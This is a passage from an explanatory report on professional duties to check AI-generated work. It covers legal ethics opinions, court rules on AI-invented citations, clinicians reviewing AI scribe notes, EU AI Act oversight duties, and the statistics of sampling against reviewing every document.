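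The American Bar Association's advisory Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, ties the degree of checking to the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations before submitting them and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. Checking only the citations already in the filing would not reveal that omission.

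Later court guidance largely rules out lighter checking. The Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, in effect since January 2025, requires anyone who uses AI to review the content thoroughly before submitting it to a court. In June 2025, the High Court in London held that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

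Being dishonest about an AI error afterwards makes the consequences much worse. In November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four AI-invented cases. But the lawyer had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

In medicine, regulators rely heavily on clinicians to review and sign AI-generated notes. Fox and colleagues explain that British regulators don't treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Their census didn't measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing. In another team's experiment, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often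 as false statements. If clinicians caught a third of the errors in scribe notes, and each flawed note had one error, about 21 percent of signed notes would still contain an error.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although these duties don't apply yet. The people overseeing a system must understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to override or stop it, but they don't have to read every output. The main exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law. It doesn't include a law firm's drafting tool, so most of the documents discussed here fall outside these rules.

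### Whether sampling can meet a duty owed for each document

Auditors can sample because they give an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, and small errors don't make that opinion wrong. But a judge relies on a particular brief and a patient on their own record, so a low error rate in other people's documents doesn't help either of them.

Suppose a law firm checks 598 citations from its earlier AI-assisted briefs and finds that all of them exist. This is evidence that the rate of invented citations is below 0.5 percent. But even at a rate of 0.5 percent, a new brief with 30 citations would have a 14 percent chance of containing at least one invented case. Looking up all 30 takes about an hour at two minutes each, so skipping that check would be hard to defend as a reasonable inquiry.

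Checking whether each case supports the argument takes much longer. A lawyer might closely read the five cases the argument depends on and spend less time on those cited for undisputed points. Many careful lawyers probably used this form of risk routing before AI. It is still risky with AI-written text, because a model can misdescribe a minor authority as easily as a major one, and the signer remains responsible for all 30 cases.

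The bar association's contract example leaves more room for sampling, because the lawyer's duty is to give the client competent advice. The opinion doesn't specify how large a test should be, though its size determines how much it proves. If a lawyer compares 20 of 200 summaries with the contracts and finds no errors, as many as 26 of the other 180 could still be wrong at 95 percent confidence. That may be acceptable for an overview of routine leases, but not for the investment fund if one of those 180 contracts lets the company's largest customer leave when ownership changes.

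Sampling can also test how well clinicians check the notes they sign. NHS England requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and to audit their own clinical documentation continually. Comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings would show how many errors clinicians are missing, though it can't replace the clinician's reading of each note.
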